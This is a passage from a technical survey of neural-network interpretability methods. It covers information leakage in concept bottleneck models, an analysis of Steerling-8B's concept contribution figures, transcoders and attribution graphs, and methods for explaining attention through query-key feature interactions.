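I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, in bits. If half of all knees with bone spurs are severe cases, knowing that a knee has spurs leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether it is severe. The soft value in the example removes all of that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

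### Right answers from uninformative concepts

In 2021, two groups showed that real models leak. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) used artificial data with three mutually exclusive concepts. The true concepts predicted the answer with 74.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. A model that used only the concepts should therefore not exceed 74.5 per cent, but the predicted concept probabilities contained further information about the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues trained their model sequentially, so the encoder's training did not reward leakage. The probabilities still depended on where an input lay relative to the boundaries between concepts, and the final layer could learn to use that information.

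In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) reduced the bottleneck to a single concept. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicts the answer from the true value of that concept. Independent and sequential models did about as well as the oracle. The jointly trained model did better, so its one concept must also carry other information about the answer. The two studies suggest that joint training encourages leakage and that sequential training reduces the risk without removing it.

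*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that a model with soft concept values still reached high accuracy on datasets whose concepts were designed to reveal nothing about the answer. With hard values, accuracy fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing.

Rounding discards information about uncertainty, which soft values also express. The 2022 study therefore ran the encoder many times with random neurons switched off, rounded the concepts in each run, and averaged the resulting answers. This kept some information about uncertainty, and the model still scored no better than it should on the uninformative datasets. A version that averaged the soft values without rounding them scored higher, which suggests that it still leaked information.

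### A leakage score of zero

Concept values can still leak information after they are rounded. For example, a jointly trained encoder could report "no bone spurs" for some knees that have them, because those cases are mild, and the reported value would then carry information about severity. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures what soft values add to hard ones. This measurement would miss such a leak if the hard values were the encoder's own rounded predictions, but comparing those predictions with the true concepts would detect it.

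*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) added a second score because concepts can leak information about each other as well as about the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both scores for four designs, training each once. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a number, and a probabilistic model (ProbCBM) represents it by a distribution. An energy-based model (ECBM) scores how well inputs, concepts and answers fit together.

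| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0 |

Concepts represented as vectors leaked about twice as much as those represented as single numbers, as expected, because a vector has more room for extra information. The ECBM's leakage score is near zero only because the model predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A leakage score is therefore meaningful only if the model has to predict the answer from its concepts alone.

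*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a remedy that changes how the encoder is trained. Ordinary training requires each internal value to be sufficient to predict its concept, but lets it carry other information too. The paper's *minimal* models add a second network that predicts the internal value from the concept. In the example, this network would receive only "bone spurs present" for both knees and could not predict 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other, so training would push the two values together.

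Some researchers don't want to eliminate leakage (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026). If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage has to predict worse. The usual alternative to leakage is to give the missing information its own channel.

### Side channels and the first concept bottleneck language models

A *side channel* is a path from the encoder to the answer that bypasses the named concepts. It is more transparent than leakage because it keeps the unnamed information separate, but the final layer may then rely on the side channel instead of the concepts.

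*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes models with and without a side channel. The text classifiers have no side channel. A small language model reads a review or news story, a layer predicts between 208 and 476 concepts suggested by ChatGPT, and a linear layer picks the category. The classifiers came within about half a percentage point of ordinary fine-tuned models on all four datasets and beat them on two.

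Sun and colleagues' labeling method probably contributes to this accuracy. Another model scores how similar each text is to each concept. A correction step then sets a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT suggested the concept for a category other than the text's own. A positive restaurant review that complains about the prices would get a zero for "overpriced". The corrected label is closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", so the concept layer learns part of the answer under the concept's name. The correction raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

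Human raters rated the match between concepts and texts 4.1 out of 5, but they saw only the texts that activated each concept most. As with SoLU's weak activations, looking only at these can miss what a concept's value means on other texts. When Sun and colleagues deleted "overpriced" from the classifier, its predictions for 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate model classified 79 per cent of these reviews as calling something overpriced. It may have misclassified the rest, or the concept may have represented general negativity in them.

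For text generation, Sun and colleagues add a concept layer to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The concepts are the categories of each dataset, such as world, sport, business and technology for news. Four numbers cannot determine the next word, so they also add a layer of unnamed neurons, and the final layer takes both as input. To stop the unnamed neurons from taking over the concepts' role, they train a linear classifier to predict the category from these neurons, and train the neurons to make the classifier fail.

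Sun and colleagues tested whether the concepts matter by setting one to a high value and the others to zero, then checking how often the generated text belonged to the chosen category.

| Dataset | Categories | Steering success, with adversarial training | Steering success, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 2 | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% |
| News | 4 | 85% | 52% |
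| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 76% | 21% |

The concept layer recognised categories about equally well with and without adversarial training, with accuracies that differed by less than half a point. But without adversarial training, the model often identified a category correctly and then relied on other neurons to write about it, so accurate concepts are no evidence that a model uses them.

Even the better version relies mostly on its side channel to predict the next word. If two sports stories produce the same four values, the concept layer contributes the same scores to both, so any difference between their predicted next words must come from the unnamed neurons. Successful steering shows that the concepts can change the subject of the text, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute to a typical prediction. The concept layer may also affect text quality. Sun and colleagues used another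 model to measure how predictable the generated text was. For Yelp reviews, the perplexity was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. They consider such differences harmless because broken text scores around 500.

### Steerling-8B's 33,732 named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, took the idea much further with Steerling-8B, which it trained from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the final version, a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing from left to right.

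The names come from an automated pipeline. A language model tagged 44 million passages, and Guide Labs merged the tags into 33,732 concepts, from broad themes to narrow topics and tones of voice. A smaller model then labelled the training text. These labels apply to whole passages, so the concept loss asks only that a concept be active somewhere in a passage. If its activation at token t is kₜ, the predicted probability that the passage contains it is

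1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

Two tokens with activations of 0.5 give 0.75, for example.

The concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer and splits the transformer's final vector h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a sum of the named concepts' vectors, each weighted by its activation, and û is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself. The residual ε is h − k̂ − û. Because the output layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from up to 32 named concepts, up to 128 unnamed ones and the residual.

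This exactness doesn't guarantee that the output depends on the named concepts. Substituting the definition of ε gives h̄ = h, as Madsen and colleagues note. In normal use, the output layer therefore receives exactly the vector that the transformer produced, whatever the named concepts are. For example, if h is (4, 3), with (1, 0) from named concepts and (2, 2) from unnamed ones, the residual is (1, 1). If the named part were (−7, 9) instead, the residual would become (9, −8), and the output would be the same. Steerling-8B therefore has a complete side channel, and only training can make the model depend on its concepts. Training randomly drops part of the residual to discourage reliance on it, and a separate loss trains the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named ones leave out.

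### What "over 84 per cent" counts

When it released the model, Guide Labs reported in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that over 84 per cent of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. Madsen and colleagues give 85.1 per cent after the main training run, 87.6 per cent after further training and 89.3 per cent for the version that follows instructions. All these figures are the developers' own. They add up the absolute contributions of the named and unnamed concepts to a token's score and divide by the same total with the residual included:

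(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

This does not say what share passes through the named concepts. Two very different models can get the same result:

| | Mostly named | Mostly unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 8 | 0.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | 0.5 | 8 |
| Residual | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reported contribution | 85% | 85% |

One of Guide Labs' own experiments shows how much the unnamed part affects the figure. In a smaller model, replacing the full table of unnamed concept vectors with a compressed one lowered the contribution from about 90 to 80 per cent, but the match between the named concepts and their most favoured words stayed the same.

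Absolute values can also mislead. If named concepts contribute 10 to a score, unnamed concepts −9 and the residual 1, the formula puts the concepts' combined share at 95 per cent, although the residual contributes half of the final score of 2.

Removing the residual is a more direct test. Guide Labs reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a residual, it scored 31 per cent on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 36 per cent with the residual. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. They kept the residual for this reason. Even a model that works well without a residual may depend mainly on unnamed concepts. Removing the named and unnamed parts separately would test this, but that experiment is missing.

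The named activations may also leak. They are soft values, and up to 32 of them are active at each token. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting text through these activations can push extra information into them. To prevent this, they often substitute the true concept labels early in training, but they phase this out because no labels are available when people use the model. None of their four interpretability measures would necessarily reveal a leak. One checks whether the right concepts are active, and another checks whether an AI judge finds that a concept's top words fit its name. A concept could score perfectly on both even if its exact activation values carried extra information. The other two measures are the contribution score and the overlap between the named and unnamed parts. The overlap, where lower is better, rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when Guide Labs trained the model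 to follow instructions.

### Steering as evidence

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. Guide Labs' steering results partly address this. For 72 random concepts, an AI judge rated how clearly the generated text expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. After the main training run, the average was 0.03 without steering, 0.91 when the prompt asked for the concept and 1.07 with steering, though steering produced worse text than prompting. About a third of the concepts did not respond to steering at any strength. A second stage of training raised the average with steering to 1.25 and also improved the text. This stage included practice in responding to steering, but shorter test runs reached 1.21 without the practice and 1.24 with it,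 so the practice probably accounts for little of the rise.

These results show that the concepts' directions can influence what the model writes, but not that the named activations determine its ordinary output. Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's direction to the transformer's layers, before the concept module, so the change can also reach the output through the unnamed concepts and the residual.

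*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) intervened more directly, replacing the named activations with chosen values. The study also tested methods on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and concluded in its title that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors". Correcting an error is a harder test than changing the topic of a text, because the named concepts must include whatever caused the error. The paper calls all of Steerling-8B's concepts medical, but Guide Labs' list also covers subjects such as law and philosophy.

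### The developers' case

Guide Labs makes a narrower claim than "inherently interpretable" suggests. Madsen and colleagues define the term as a guarantee about specific questions, such as how much a concept added to a score, and explicitly say it does not make the whole model understandable. On those questions, Steerling-8B has advantages over a sparse autoencoder fitted after training. The concept list stays the same from one training run to the next. If someone edits a named activation and leaves the other parts unchanged, the decomposition exactly predicts the immediate change in every token's score. The unexplained residual is also reported openly.

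The names also seem to be good. In a blind comparison, people rated how well each label fit a list of characteristic words. Guide Labs' automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, labels written by other people averaged 3.50, and labels for similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72.

In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (2025), the developers Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo mainly argue that interpretability is a "fixed tax" that does not grow with the model. Madsen and colleagues support this by training models with and without the concept module over a wide range of computing budgets. The module makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters and would be a smaller share of a larger model. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but behind four other models that scored 60 to 67. All six of these models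 used at least twice as much computing power as Steerling-8B.

This is good evidence that developers can add a concept module with little loss in performance. It is weaker evidence that a model can predict text through concepts with so little loss, because the residual leaves the transformer's output intact. The design in the 2025 post had no residual and reportedly still performed close to ordinary models, which conflicts with the later experiment. Compression may explain the difference. The later model's compressed table limits the unnamed concepts to 256 directions, out of more than 2,000 in the transformer's vector, so removing the residual discards much of that vector.

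### The transformer that computes the concepts

In Steerling-8B, a 32-layer transformer produces the vector from which the module predicts its concepts. The decomposition may show that "contract law" raised the score of "liable", but it does not show how the model recognised that the text was about contract law, or whether it reasoned correctly about the contract. Like the toy network's selector, Steerling-8B, Koh and colleagues' encoder, and Sun and colleagues' language models all have named outputs but leave the computation that produces them unexplained.

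Most of that opacity is probably an unexplained remainder, since ordinary transformers compute such vectors too. Guide Labs has already trained matched baselines, so researchers could check this by fitting the same sparse autoencoders to models with and without the concept module and seeing which are harder to explain.

Displacement is more likely inside the module. Stronger pressure on the residual favors moving its information into the unnamed concepts or the exact activation values of the named ones. One could test this by training several models with different amounts of residual dropout, then rounding each model's named activations to 0 or 1 while keeping the unnamed concepts and the residual fixed. If rounding hurt performance more in the models with smaller residuals, the higher contribution scores would partly reflect leakage.

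## Transcoders: readable MLP layers and unexplained attention

A *transcoder* is a separate network trained to imitate one MLP layer of a finished model, whereas the readable part of a concept bottleneck model is built in during training. The transcoder's features are easier to interpret than neurons, so replacing the MLP layers with transcoders lets researchers trace how one feature influences another as the model makes a prediction. The first versions of this method didn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, which is the most important step on some prompts. Later methods explain attention as well, but so far they explain the MLP layers less well in return.

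### Imitating an MLP layer

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. A transcoder is itself an MLP with one hidden layer, but a much wider one than the layer it imitates. It takes the same input x, computes a list of feature activations z, and uses them to estimate the layer's output:

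z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training a transcoder minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. A sparse autoencoder has the same kind of objective but rebuilds its own input. It can therefore show which features are present at one point in the model, but not how an MLP layer turns its input into its output.

Each transcoder feature reads one direction, e, and writes another, d. If feature i is in an earlier layer than feature j, its direct contribution to the input of feature j at the same token is

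zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

For example, an activation of 4 and a dot product of 0.5 give a contribution of 2. Only the activation depends on the text, since the dot product comes from the weights. Sparse autoencoder features before and after an MLP layer have no such fixed connection, because one affects the other through thousands of neurons, and the effect depends on which of them are active. An experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but it would not show whether English surnames also activate it.

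Researchers can also use the weights to work out what a feature responds to without looking at any text. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how strongly each token's embedding would activate one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small. The top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably detects Eastern European surnames. In a blind comparison on a larger model, they looked at the examples that activated each feature most strongly and found a clear pattern for 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features, too small a difference to favour either method.

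### From imitation to attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all of a model's MLP layers at once with cross-layer transcoders, a variant in which a feature can write to several later layers. The resulting *replacement model* has the original attention heads but readable imitations of the MLP layers. For an 18-layer model, the best replacement's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, which the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

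A replacement that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each imitation and the original, and add it back as a constant. The outputs then match exactly by construction, as with Steerling-8B's residual, so the match does not prove that the two models use the same mechanisms.

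An *attribution graph* is a map of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the errors and the candidate next tokens. The weight of an edge is the source node's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target node, summed over all the direct routes between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts of the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by a fifth.

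In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used such a graph to study why Qwen-3 14B continued the text "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". The graph contained features for "accountant", which fed into features that favour "an" over "a". The model had therefore represented the noun before choosing the article. When they set such features to zero across many prompts, the probability of a correct "an" fell. The step from "accountant" to "an" happens at a single token position, so the explanation depends little on knowing why attention heads attended to particular positions.

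### Freezing attention and normalisation

The edges into a feature add up to its input only if every step between features is linear. Transcoders remove the MLP nonlinearity from these steps, but the softmax that turns attention scores into weights and the division in layer normalisation are also nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore hold the attention weights and normalisation denominators fixed at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt.

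Suppose a feature of strength s affects both how much attention its token receives and what a head copies from that token. The token has an attention score of s, and the only other token has a score of 0 and nothing to copy. The head's output is then s · eˢ/(eˢ + 1), which is 0.73 for s = 1 and 1.76 for s = 2. Doubling the feature more than doubles the output because the head also attends more to the feature's token. If we freeze the attention weight at 0.73, doubling the feature exactly doubles the output, to 1.46.

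Normalisation causes a similar problem because it makes each output entry depend on every input entry. In a simplified version that divides a vector by its length, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If the first input entry doubles to 6, the result is (0.83, 0.55), so the second output entry falls even though its input is still 4. With the divisor frozen at 5, the result is (1.2, 0.8), and each output entry depends only on the matching input entry.

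Freezing is a reasonable way to divide the work, since one can first study what heads copy and then why they attend where they do. But it limits the experiments that Ameisen and colleagues use to check their graphs. When they suppress a feature in the original model, they keep the attention patterns from the undisturbed run. Such an experiment can confirm an edge in the graph, but it can't show that the feature also changes where later heads attend. The researchers also compared the effects of disturbances in the local replacement model with the effects of the same disturbances in the original. The effects became less alike with each layer, especially in size, and the researchers suspect that the missing normalisation is the reason.

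### "Sally" and "(B)"

On some prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found the resulting graphs "essentially useless". In one example, a text about visiting Aunt Sally breaks off after a second "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, continues it with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" as the next word and to the prediction itself. These edges are correct, but they don't explain why the model copied "Sally" instead of "visiting" or "loved", because the graph omits the QK circuit's match between the two uses of "Aunt".

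In this case, researchers already knew the mechanism from earlier work on small models. The gap was harder to fill for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865). The model answers "B", and the graph traces this to the token "B" and to a feature that is active on the tokens after it. The graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues searched further and found three features that are active on correct answers. They showed by intervention that these features matter, but could only guess at how attention used them.

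We also can't conclude that a word was irrelevant from missing edges in a graph with frozen attention. When the 18-layer model is asked to complete an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N, it writes "DAG", and the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which no edge represents.

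All of this is an unexplained remainder, since transcoders leave the original model's weights unchanged. For the same reason, we don't need a matched baseline to rule out displacement. In the Dual-Stream Transformer, by contrast, the limits on what heads may copy could have caused training to move computation into the QK circuit.

The limitation also extends beyond language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to an image generator and again treats attention weights as constants, leaving their explanation to future work.

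### Expanding an attention score

Four months after *Circuit Tracing*, the same group published a fix in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). Before the softmax, an attention score is the product of a vector from the position receiving information (the query side) and a vector from a position that information might come from (the key side). If we write both vectors as sums of features, we can multiply out the product.

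Let x be the residual stream on the query side and x′ the stream on the key side. A sparse autoencoder splits them into

x = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + b + ε

x′ = Σⱼ z′ⱼdⱼ + b + ε′

where b is a constant bias and ε and ε′ are the parts that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. With W for the product of the head's query and key matrices, including the usual scaling, the score is

xᵀWx′ = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢz′ⱼ (dᵢᵀWdⱼ) + terms that contain b, ε or ε′

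Kamath and colleagues call the terms of this sum *QK attributions*. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out for the same expansion, the factor dᵢᵀWdⱼ depends only on the weights, so it measures how well two features match for a given head regardless of the text.

Kamath and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". The model looks from the second "Mary" to "Sue" and predicts "Sue". Two pairs of features contribute strongly to this. With illustrative numbers, and with activations in brackets, the four products might be:

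| Feature on the second "Mary" | "Comes after 'Mary'" on "Sue" (1) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" on "Sue" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | 0.3 | 3.0 |

The first entry is 2 × 1 × 1.5, where 1.5 is the match between the two features. The four entries add up to 6.7, and if the bias and error terms add 0.3, the score is 7. Nearly all of the score comes from the diagonal, so the head attends to "Sue" for two separate reasons that the score alone would not reveal. The word followed "Mary" before, and it belongs to an aunt's name.

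Real tables are much larger. If a hundred features are active at each position, there are 10,000 products per head for a single pair of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues had anticipated this "quadratic explosion". In practice, researchers sort the products by size and read the largest.

### Finding the heads that matter

A large model has many heads, and most of them have nothing to do with a given edge. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate *head loadings*, which measure how much each head contributes to an edge. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, the loading of head h is

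zₛzₜ (dₜᵀ O_h V_h dₛ) · A_h

Here O_hV_h is the head's OV circuit, and A_h is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Suppose the activations are 1 and two heads have OV strengths of 2 and 3. If the first head's attention weight on the source is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1, their loadings are 1.8 and 0.3. The first head accounts for 86 per cent of the attention part of the edge, so its QK attributions are the ones worth reading.

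Head loadings are easy to calculate only between neighbouring layers. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and information can pass between them through any sequence of heads. Across five layers with 20 heads each, there are about four million such sequences, including those that skip layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting sparse autoencoders to the residual stream at every layer, so each edge runs only from one layer to the next.

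### Testing the new explanations

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only where the selected heads compute their attention scores. The heads could still copy the word if they attended to it. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead, so those features help determine where the heads attend.

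The researchers had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. Other heads apparently start to attend to "Sally" when the usual ones stop, which is another instance of the hydra effect.

An earlier step has to mark "Sally" as an aunt's name. In that step, the attributions pair a "first name" feature on "Sally" with a feature on "Aunt" for titles that precede names. The head attends from "Sally" to "Aunt" and copies the title information to "Sally".

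For the multiple-choice question, the attributions pair a "correct answer" feature on the key side with a query-side feature that represents being about to answer such a question. The query-side bias also contributes, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even without a question. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to A or C, the model's answer changed as this explanation predicts.

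That explains how the model finds the answer it has marked as correct, but only partly explains how it marks that answer. Features for 1945 and for the end of the war seem to contribute, but the rest remains hidden in error nodes, which represent whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct.

When asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, the model says yes, and if the question has "red" instead, it says no. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they don't. Both groups copy fairly similar information about "banana", but they turn it into different features, "plausible property" or "discordant statement". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour in the question.

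The decisive comparison therefore happens in the QK circuits. In a graph with frozen attention, a yes and a no would both appear to come from "banana", and the graph would not show why they differ. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" only on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also seem to check whether sums such as 18 + 5 = 23 are correct.

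A QK circuit is well suited to such comparisons because it multiplies features. If we write yellow as +1 and red as −1 on both sides, the product is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. As the XOR example showed, no single weighted sum with a threshold can make this distinction. Freezing attention can thus hide a step that a simple linear explanation cannot replace.

### What the repair costs

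Kamath and colleagues connect residual-stream features through the original MLP layers, which gives up part of what transcoders had achieved, because the effect of one feature on another is no longer linear there. The edges in their graphs are local estimates that may hold only for the prompt being studied. The team had also tried keeping the transcoders and adding features for the attention layers, for example with multi-token transcoders, which imitate attention. But errors then accumulated from layer to layer until they dominated the graphs. Work on that approach continues, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs of this kind for a small Qwen model.

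The gap in the explanation has moved from attention to the MLP layers, although the model has not changed. Someone who compares only the graphs could mistake this for displacement.

Kamath and colleagues also list things that QK attributions leave out. A token's score does not by itself determine how much attention the token receives, because the softmax compares it with the scores of all the others. In the Mary Sue example, "Sue" has a score of 7. If 20 other tokens each have a score of 2, "Sue" gets 88 per cent of the attention, but if they each have a score of 4, it gets half. Researchers can look up the attributions of competing tokens, but the method doesn't identify which of them matter.

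The features also don't explain how attention uses word order. If a text mentions several aunts, the model should usually attend to the most recent one. Many models encode position by rotating each token's query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position. This information is not in the residual stream, so no feature there can account for it.

Generalising from one prompt is also risky. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) returned to one of the heads that had selected the answer "B" and looked at its strongest examples in ordinary text. None of those they inspected contained a multiple-choice question. The head seems to have the broader role of finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. It behaves similarly when the model classifies the sentiment of a text or follows a dialogue, but with entirely different features.

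Another attention head links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". For individual years, the attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the next three digits, which suggests that the head links the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tested all of these years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The explanations for individual years had not revealed this limit, although each had seemed right.

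Even so, attributions can help explain attention that looks random. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The strongest attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature, which an earlier head had copied to the "a". The head appears to respond to places that don't belong together. When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, so the mismatch increases attention but explains only part of the original 0.87.

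### Tracing attention without a replacement model

Some methods from 2026 explain attention directly from the original model. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, present one called ACC++. It splits a head's QK matrix Ω into pairs of directions by singular value decomposition:

Ω = Σₖ σₖuₖvₖᵀ

Each direction uₖ on the query side interacts only with its partner vₖ on the key side, with strength σₖ. The method also splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier heads, MLP layers and embeddings. Each pairing of an output with a direction is a candidate "signal". ACC++ ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight and removes them one at a time, starting with the largest, until the weight falls below a threshold. It treats the removed signals as the explanation for the head's attention to that position,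 then repeats the procedure for the heads that produced them.

ACC++ deals with two of the gaps in QK attributions. It calculates the full softmax after each removal, so a signal that raises every token's score equally gets no credit. It also applies the positional rotations to the token vectors before the analysis, so they no longer complicate the QK matrix.

Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on sentences that name two people and break off just as one gives something to the other, so the model should supply the recipient's name. For Gemma-2 2B, its circuits averaged 215 connections, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. In GPT-2 small, the circuits showed that one head finds the right name in different ways depending on word order. The head uses a signal that automated labels describe as "second item in a parallel pair" when the right name comes second, and more general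 cues about sentence structure when it comes first.

Many of the signals remain hard to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each signal, and another judged whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. In GPT-2 small, 63 per cent of signals passed, compared with 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. Franco and colleagues designed this lenient test to separate patterns from noise.

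ACC++ traces the causes of attention but not of MLP outputs, the reverse of the first attribution graphs. It can show that an MLP layer sent the signal that made a head attend to "Dallas", but not what caused the MLP layer to send it. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traces credit through MLP layers as well as through queries, keys and values. Like ACC++, it doesn't use a replacement model, but it works with whole components and neurons instead of learned features.

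Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a feature that the researcher already has in mind. They collect pairs of queries and keys in which the feature matches and pairs in which it does not, and keep everything else the same. They then subtract one average product from the other:

ΔC = E[qkᵀ | match] − E[qkᵀ | no match]

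Suppose queries and keys have two coordinates. The first is +1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second represents something unrelated. The product of the first coordinates is 1 when the categories match and −1 when they don't. The products that involve the second coordinate have the same average in both cases. Subtracting the averages for mismatched pairs from those for matched pairs leaves 2 for the first coordinates and zeros everywhere else, so ΔC picks out the direction that represents the category.

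Lee and colleagues studied attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that find the items of a requested category in a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and vehicles, corresponded to a single direction. Swapping the keys' components along these five directions moved attention from items of one category to items of another. Some of the attention did not move, so the heads must also use other information.

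Attention heads that work out which box contains an object such as jam use two mechanisms, one based on the object's position in the list and the other on its identity. Changing both moved most of the attention to a different box. The method can also split each attention score into a part for order, a part for identity and an unexplained part, which shows how much is left unexplained for every token.

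The method's main limitation is that researchers have to know which feature to look for. In tests on small artificial heads, it also failed to recover the right number of dimensions when the features needed more dimensions than the head had. In those cases, the head stored the features in superposition. Lee and colleagues don't know how common this is in real models.

### Whether the readable features belong to the MLP layer

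Graphs with transcoders also depend on the features describing the MLP layers well. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons they were supposed to replace. Many features were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same reading and writing directions. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these "neuron features" made up 58 per cent of feature activations in the smallest model and 83 per cent in the largest. They were much rarer in early layers.

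The other features have a weaker connection to the original model. They varied more between transcoders trained from different random starting points. They also poorly matched how the MLP layer's output responds to small changes in its input, while neuron features matched it well. Some may therefore describe patterns that help a transcoder imitate the layer but that the layer doesn't use to compute its output.

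Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from the original model's neurons. They kept only the most active neurons at each token and added a trained linear map to correct the result. This model predicted the original model's outputs more closely than a replacement model with transcoders did, even though it reproduced the MLP layers' outputs less accurately. So part of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on predictions.

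Transcoders still have advantages. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each of 1,500 common two-word phrases. The feature's strongest example contained the phrase in 76 per cent of cases, while the neuron's almost never did. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when judged only by their strongest activations, but clearly less so over the full range, as in the SoLU models. By changing how they trained transcoders, they could also make the remaining features into combinations of a few neurons, with little loss in reconstruction.

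## Cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders: reconstruction error and lost steps

Unlike basic transcoders, those behind Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs let a single feature write to the outputs of several MLP layers. This makes the graphs shorter and more complete, but a dictionary of such features can reproduce all of the model's MLP outputs while leaving out a step the model took to compute them.

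### Reading at one layer, writing to many

A *cross-layer transcoder* has its own set of features for every MLP layer. The features at layer l read the residual stream at that point, xₗ:

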